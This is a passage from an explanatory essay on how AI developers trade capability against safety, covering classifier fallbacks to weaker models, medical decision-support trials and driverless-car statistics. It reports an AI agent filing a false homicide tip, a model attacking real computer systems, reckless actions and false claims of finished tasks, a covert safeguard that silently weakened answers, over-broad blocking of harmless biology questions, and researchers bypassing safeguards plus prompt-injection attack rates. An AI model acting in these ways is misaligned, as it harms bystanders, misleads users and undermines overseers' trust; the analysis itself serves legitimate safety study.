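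The average fallback rate can hide how much biologists are affected. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests because its classifier could not yet reliably identify the dangerous ones. If 2% of all sessions concern biology and every one of them falls back to Opus 4.8, they add only two percentage points to the overall rate, but biologists using Fable 5 get little more than Opus 4.8.

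Many people with no interest in research also lost access to the stronger model for some questions. The broad classifier grouped questions about symptoms and lab results with virology, so they went to a weaker model that might leave out something the patient needs. Such questions are rarely part of planning a biological attack, so keeping the stronger model from answering them, considered alone, prevents almost no harm. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

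On 7 August, Anthropic announced a better classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic eliminated most of the biology fallbacks while keeping its protections on dual-use subjects, which shows how many of them came from a crude classifier.

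#### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. When a request concerned the development of leading language models, it limited the quality of its help without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, where few users would look. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026, *11th June 2026*). Willison, a software blogger, thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restrictions entirely.

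Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and flag fewer honest requests, which lowers n in the terms used above.

But secrecy also raises c. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered won't know to check the answer more carefully or use another product, and may accept bad advice or abandon a good idea because a badly written experiment failed. Users won't leave over a weakening they haven't noticed, so the developer couldn't judge the harm from low complaint and departure rates. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

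### The suspension of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known time the US had used export control powers in this way.

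The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow finding that did not justify a recall. Perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible at present, so Anthropic believed the same standard would stop almost every new release by any leading developer. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

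Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who used the bypass would therefore have gained nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, and most were available to anyone who wanted to repeat the test.

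The finding is also a problem for the fallback, because if Opus 4.8 can do these tasks, sending them to Opus 4.8 doesn't prevent them. Anthropic says the tasks were at the edge of what its safeguards cover, where it blocks routine defensive work out of caution. That is a reasonable use of a safety margin, but it means some honest users are switched to a weaker model even though the switch removes no uplift on their task.

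Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Until then, its users had to use an older Claude model or a rival's product for nearly three weeks.

As protection against misuse alone, the new classifier was a bad tradeoff. It left a larger number of honest programmers with the weaker model to close a gap that, by Anthropic's own account, had given attackers no advantage. It could still be worthwhile if a later version of the technique would have reached something dangerous. It may also have helped restore access to the model, which mattered a great deal to the users who had lost it altogether.

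The episode suggests that a bypass should be judged by how much it adds to what users can already do. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

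### Does the fallback remove uplift?

Falling back to a weaker model removes uplift only if the classifier catches the dangerous request, the weaker model cannot fulfil it, and the attacker has no equally good tool elsewhere. If any condition fails, the fallback just adds friction.

Anthropic's evidence on the classifier is fairly strong. With the safeguards on, Fable 5 made no progress in the company's hacking tests, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. In a bug bounty, people spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal bypasses, and says it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they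 do much damage.

This approach deliberately makes misuse harder, which can still prevent harm. Some attackers will give up, and others will attract attention while they search for a way through. It works least well against a patient state agency, one of the adversaries Anthropic worries about in biology.

There is less evidence that the weaker model is unable to help. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But in the hacking tests just mentioned, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The tests therefore measured the effect of a refusal, not how far an attacker would get with the answers Opus 4.8 gives in the real product.

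Direct comparisons between GPT-5.3-Codex and its fallback model, GPT-5.2, give conflicting results. OpenAI built 15 simulated networks and counted a success if a model completed the attack at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 80% of them and GPT-5.2 on 47%. The gap is partly an artefact, because OpenAI reports no GPT-5.2 result for four of the networks and counts them as failures. The table uses only the 11 networks with results for both models. Its other rows come from the security company Irregular, which tested the models independently and reported average success rates.

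| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: complete attacks on 11 simulated networks | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.2, the supposedly safer model, did as well as or better than GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's tasks. Irregular ran the two with different supporting software, so small differences in their results mean little. Still, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concludes that GPT-5.3-Codex appears "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and struggles to keep its reasoning coherent over several stages of an attack. OpenAI's longer exercises may well have detected an improvement in persistence that Irregular's shorter tasks missed. This evidence suggests that the fallback removed some ability to carry out complete attacks but much less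 ability to help with the separate steps, so an attacker skilled enough to join the steps together would have lost little.

In biology, the gap between Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 5, is probably wider. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful for both gene therapy and designing dangerous viruses. Without any training for the task, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could create serious risk, but gives no figure for the difference.

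Anthropic itself is uncertain how much harm its restrictions avert. In April, it believed that the risk of catastrophe from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, though it stressed that it was uncertain. In June, it blocked nearly all biology requests to a model of similar strength, and in August it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. These positions are compatible, since even a small risk of catastrophe can justify strict measures. But whether the risk justified a broad classifier or only a narrow one depended on a probability that Anthropic could only guess.

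### The fallback for Fable 5.2

The same system now covers Fable 5.2, and the newer Opus models have their own fallbacks. The table shows which model answers when a classifier flags a request.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Development of leading language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
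| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and still advises against using it for professional biology or drug development. It reports that, as of September 2026, false positives were least common in biology, distillation and language-model development, which implies that they were more common in cybersecurity. Where Anthropic bills by use, someone who asks a harmless biology question that gets flagged pays for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

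Biology requests that once fell back to Opus 4.8 now fall back to Opus 5, which is better at biology. This helps honest users, but also any attackers whose requests Opus 5 answers. Anthropic thinks the improvement is too small to matter for serious attacks, but it judged the next model, Opus 5.5, capable enough in biology to need classifiers like those of Fable 5. A developer who upgrades the fallback model therefore has to test again whether it lacks the dangerous ability.

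Other companies' models also reduce the benefit of a fallback. OpenAI wrote in February that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. When that happens, p₀ rises towards p₁, and falling back from a model of the same strength no longer prevents much harm. Until then, a fallback can give defenders time, provided they have the stronger model and use it to repair their software.

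Developers use trusted access to try to get dangerous models to defenders before attackers have them. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and offered it to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates it "Critical", above the "High" rating GPT-5.3-Codex received as a precaution nine months earlier. If the defenders who need such a model can't pass verification, delaying its wider release protects nobody, because the vulnerabilities will still be there when attackers get an equally strong model.

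## The case for deploying the strongest model

People who favour deploying the strongest model argue that it is safer in some ways, because it understands more of the context, detects dangers that a weaker model misses and follows its safety instructions more reliably. For example, a suicidal user may ask a seemingly ordinary question about medicine, and only a model that connects it with an earlier remark will recognise the risk. On this view, W is larger than S in the break-even formula, so deploying a weaker model does harm even if no users leave.

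A better model may also withhold less of what people need, which matters because most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical tests were omissions. When Anthropic tested its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of them, Opus 4.8 0.35% and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 0.40%. But those tests used no system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. In the Claude app, which has one, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both refused 0.49%, so the stronger model had no advantage there.

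### OpenAI's routing of distressed users

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon switch to a stronger model when its system detected signs of acute distress in a conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The stronger model would be a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that, in the company's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

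By the end of the month, the router was stepping in whenever a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, not just in emergencies, The Decoder reported. Some breadth is unavoidable because the cases OpenAI most wants to catch are so rare. The company estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a router catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. It would then switch about 1,000 messages that didn't need it, or about 11 for every one that did. These false positives should do much less harm than those of Fable 5's classifier, because they give the user a stronger model instead of a weaker answer.

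Many users still objected. In the OpenAI forum thread *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a paying subscriber complained of choosing GPT-4o for its personality and empathy but repeatedly getting GPT-5. For such a user, the more capable model was a worse product. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users still had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. The loudest complaints came from a Reddit forum whose members, The Decoder notes, are far more engaged than most ChatGPT users, many of whom never choose a model.

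### How much of the improvement came from training

OpenAI soon stopped relying on the stronger model. On 3 October, it released a new version of GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, trained with advice from mental health experts to recognise and respond to distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this version did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations, so the router began sending them to it when users had chosen a non-reasoning model. Those users got help sooner. The change suggests that the original gap came at least partly from training that the faster model had lacked.

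OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for the retrained model. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and clinicians separately compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Subject | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, October GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
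|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-5 is more useful here because they appeared less than two months apart, so most of the difference probably reflects the new training and not greater general ability. GPT-4o differs from the new model in both training and general ability, and the clinicians' comparison can't separate the two effects. OpenAI published no separate result for the routing, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped. The scores also measure agreement with OpenAI's idea of a good answer. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the answers they rated. None of the figures measure what happened to the users afterwards.

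Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm are a counterexample to the idea that stronger models handle distress better. Anthropic judged that, without a system prompt, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 74% of conversations, Opus 4.8 in 61% and Mythos 5 in 54%. The margins of error are wide, up to 14 points either way, but the stronger models scored lower. Among other faults, Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and they have not been shown to reduce the urge to self-harm.

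Anthropic then rewrote the app's system prompt to address these faults. With the app's instructions, Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5) rose to 96%, Opus 4.8 reached 85% and Sonnet 4.6 reached 82%. This fits the claim that stronger models follow safety instructions better, although Anthropic wrote the new instructions to address this model's faults. A company that builds its own product on the strongest model without such instructions may therefore give distressed users worse answers than it would with an older model.

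A fairer test of capability compares models of different sizes from the same generation. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering the user or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight. Opus 5.5, the larger model of the same generation, did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most. Larger models therefore seem to behave better than smaller ones of similar age, but newer models also improve on older ones of the same size. A developer that falls back to an older model usually gives up the advantages of both size and newer training.

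### Resisting planted instructions

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the files, emails or web pages an agent reads. For example, an email that the agent has to summarise might contain hidden instructions to send the user's private messages to a stranger. Prompt injection is a good test of the case for strong models because the agent has to understand whose instructions to follow.

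Anthropic gave attackers many attempts at each scenario and let them refine their methods. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column shows the results with the addition of improved outside safeguards that Anthropic had developed but not yet deployed.

| Model | Writing code | Operating a computer | Using a browser | Browser, with improved safeguards |
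|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 0.43% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% | 1.16% |

In coding and computer use, the two Mythos models resisted attacks far better than the weaker models. An attack on a coding agent was about 16 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. Sonnet 4.6's coding result overstates its vulnerability, because the attacking program had practised on it. In the browser, however, Mythos 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8 and five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview, an earlier model that is slightly less capable on most tasks. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee greater resistance.

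The outside safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. With the improved safeguards, Sonnet 4.6 was safer in a browser than an unprotected Mythos Preview. With the safeguards Anthropic was using at the time, the models' safety ranking reversed, and 6.5% of browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 but only 0.5% against Opus 4.8. On the day Fable 5 came out, a customer worried about malicious web pages had a good reason to keep the weaker model.

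Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off. This comes closer to isolating capability, because it compares the same model, with the same training, at different amounts of reasoning. For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but more reasoning may help an agent recognise a trick in one setting and lead it to justify following one in another.

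### The false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5

An incident in July 2026 shows the kind of mistake people expect from a weak agent. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police form for tips. It filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

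Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A model with better judgement might have realised that a false murder tip was unacceptable even though no rule mentioned it. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

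The incident is weak evidence for using a stronger model, because nobody reported giving the same task to one. Haiku 4.5 was also an old model by then, so its age may have mattered as much as its size. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases in which Claude models got around restrictions. Anthropic considers them all much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier, which involved larger models. Haiku's tip wasted a little police time, while Mythos 5 had the skill to break into a company's database. When Anthropic simulated one of those earlier incidents, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

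### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early deployment also argue that waiting for a safer system can lead to more deaths than releasing an imperfect one. In the best-known calculation, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

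Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or how quickly people would adopt them, so Kalra and Groves calculated road deaths under hundreds of combinations of assumptions. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all the short-term comparisons and in every long-term one. In many of the long-term cases, the difference exceeded half a million lives.

An invented example shows how such a large number can arise. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Under the permissive policy, driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers gradually take over 20% of all driving in the first decade. A software update then makes them 90% safer than human drivers, and they keep the same share of driving for a second decade. Under the strict policy, the cars are already 90% safer when they arrive at the start of the second decade, and they spread at the same speed.

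| Lives saved | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 4,000 | 72,000 | 76,000 |
| Strict policy | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 40,000 extra lives saved come from the slightly safer cars. The other 36,000 are saved because the permissive policy already has a large fleet on the road when the cars become much safer. That policy would still save more lives overall if the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, because it would lose 4,000 lives in the first decade and save 36,000 in the second. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that early cars will improve and that people will keep using them. Kalra and Groves recognised that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, even if the car involved was fairly safe.

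This head start is probably worth less for language models. A developer can move millions of users to a new model in a day, so waiting a month allows roughly as much harm as the new model would have prevented in that month. The argument also assumes that people know the new system is safer. Kalra and Groves made that a condition of release, but a developer has to establish it.

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That reduction is between the two stricter thresholds in the RAND study, which suggests that keeping these cars off the road now would cause many injuries. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only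 about three over the same distance, at the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra used in an earlier RAND study, *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Waymo didn't fully follow the permissive policy either. Its cars started in limited areas and expanded gradually. California later barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to the same Fortune article, but they kept operating on city streets. Their crash record is better evidence for releasing a capable system under restrictions than for releasing one everywhere at once.

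### More use and harder tasks

A stronger model can cause more harm in total even if it makes fewer mistakes per task, because people use it more and trust it with harder work. Anthropic compares such a model to an expert mountain guide, whom clients trust with harder climbs. If the error rate halves and use triples, the number of errors rises by 50%.

Whether total harm also rises depends on how people would otherwise have done the extra work. Suppose a weaker model fails at 4% of 1,000 routine tasks and each failure costs $100, for a total of $4,000. A stronger model fails at only 1% of those tasks, which reduces the cost to $1,000. But its users now also give it 500 harder tasks, where it fails 3% of the time and each failure costs $1,000. Those failures add $15,000, for a total of $16,000.

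If nobody would have attempted the harder tasks without the stronger model, releasing it quadrupled the damage, and only the value of the extra work can justify the release. If people would have done those tasks anyway and failed 5% of the time, their mistakes would have cost $25,000. The total with the weaker model would then have been $29,000, so the stronger model nearly halves the damage. Driverless cars similarly prevent injuries when they replace human drivers but add some risk when they lead to trips that nobody would otherwise have taken.

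A stronger model may not make fewer serious mistakes per task when it works as an agent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also refused slightly fewer malicious coding requests, about 90% compared with 95%, but helped with more of the legitimate ones.

All the extra harm in the invented example comes from the 500 harder tasks. An organisation that adopts the stronger model but gives it only the same 1,000 routine tasks cuts the cost of its mistakes from $4,000 to $1,000. It loses that benefit if it treats the upgrade as a reason to stop checking the work or to let the model make decisions that people used to make.

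## The case for limiting what the system may do, not how capable it is

A middle option is to deploy the strong model but limit what it may do. Its supporters think such limits can provide most of the safety people expect from a weaker model. An organisation can limit the model's authority by requiring a person to approve its decisions. It can also limit who can use the model, as trusted access does, or limit the form of its output to offering options or warning of likely mistakes.

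Limits on authority mainly address mistakes. A developer worried about misuse has to limit who can use the system. Limits on authority also create more work for the person who approves the system's actions. Two medical systems show how well this arrangement can work.

### A diagnostic chatbot that may not tell patients its diagnosis

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and works out what may be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. g-AMIE may take a patient's history, but it may not give them a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or referral. A primary care doctor reads the case later and decides what to tell the patient.

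g-AMIE consists of three programs built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One interviews the patient, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. It then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, because a model trained to be helpful may give such advice when a worried patient presses for it. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the symptoms could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that point.

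The third program writes a medical note with the likely diagnosis, the alternatives and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees these beside the full transcript, can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. g-AMIE therefore does all the diagnostic reasoning it can, and the limit applies only to what it does with the result.

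Patient actors performed each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of 20 other clinicians (ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants). The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Another 20 doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and 19 independent doctors rated the results. An automated grader scored the diagnoses and plans in the second and third rows of the table.

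| Result | g-AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Share of the correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewing doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
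| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These figures probably understate what the human clinicians can do. Nobody had trained them to work by text or to hold back advice, and doctors are used to telling patients what they think. In addition, all the researchers worked for Google's parent company. The study shows that a strong model can do useful work within this kind of limit. Because it didn't include an unrestricted AMIE or a weaker model for comparison, it can't show that the limit makes patients safer.

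The results of the doctors' review are less encouraging. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When they reviewed the human clinicians' work, the reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the doctors' cases and 10 of the other group's. The independent raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

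Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what a good note is for, and that a better first draft has more room to get worse. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up or reported incorrectly. Such errors can affect a diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

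The limit also makes patients wait. Someone who needs urgent care gets no individual advice until a doctor reads the case, and if the wait is long, that is itself an error of omission. Reviewers often had to add a recommendation for more urgent care, and they complained that the system gave them too few ways to arrange it or to contact the patient directly. A clinic that used g-AMIE would need a faster route for such patients.

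Other services involve people sooner. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations and has a doctor rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over. This shortens the wait, but Mo can handle only as many conversations as the available doctors can follow. ASHABot, which advises community health workers in India, passes on only the questions it can't answer, and nurse-midwives vote on a reply. This saves them much of their time, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers that the chatbot gives confidently.

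### An assistant that interrupts only when it detects a mistake

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision trees to its electronic records to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, and with the help of other quality programmes, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%. But the decision trees covered few conditions and helped little with the many other decisions a clinical officer makes in a day.

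In 2024, Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), the replacement, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record automatically each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or medication. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision and can leave it unchanged.

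Penda spent months adjusting when the alerts appeared. It first planned to check the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found retracting it awkward. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required the clinics to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda also stopped the system from suggesting tests that its clinics didn't offer, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It chose speed over the better reasoning of slower models because advice is useless once the patient has left.

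Good alerts alone had little effect in the first month, when clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than colleagues for whom the system ran invisibly. They left far fewer unresolved after Penda appointed staff in each clinic to coach the others and told clinicians how their own record compared with their colleagues'. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, because the share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

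Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
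| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The two columns together imply how common errors were. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%. By the same calculation, treatment errors fell from about 55% to 48%. AI Consult prevented many errors, but far more remained than it prevented.

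The panel saw only the written records, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would have seemed to make an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

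### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

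Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI Consult group. The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 401 saw one without it. The margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't establish any benefit.

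The trial also did not rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so if five per 1,000 is right and applies to all of them, the tool prevents about five failures a day. It costs about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that clinicians with the tool saved on antibiotics.

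A 14-day trial can also miss serious errors that are discovered later. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. If nobody had discovered the defect within two weeks, the trial would have recorded no failure. One story can't show how often this happens, but Penda designed the tool to provide this kind of benefit.

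The trial's most important finding for the middle view comes from a panel of Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

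Stubbornness explains only part of this, because clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, while at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Most of them had probably accepted one part of a good recommendation and left out another. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching in the earlier study had led clinicians to act on more of the alerts.

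### The same limits in American device law

In the United States, a company can keep software for health professionals outside medical device regulation by limiting it in similar ways. According to FDA guidance, the software must meet all four conditions of an exemption that Congress created in 2016. The table gives examples from the current version of that guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces.

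| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses the scan itself |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Lists treatments for glaucoma in order of priority | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
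| The professional can check the basis for the recommendation and need not rely primarily on it | Shows which guidelines apply to a patient with kidney failure, and why | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing what information it used |

The last two conditions limit the software's audience and authority, much as Google and Penda did, but the first restricts the data the software can use. A program that doesn't analyse a scan may give worse advice than one that does, so a company that wants the exemption may have to limit its product's capability as well as its authority.

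In September 2022, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly, treating software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. King & Spalding objects in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the law requires only that the software support or provide recommendations. Senator Bill Cassidy also complained in 2024 that the FDA had departed from the law, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

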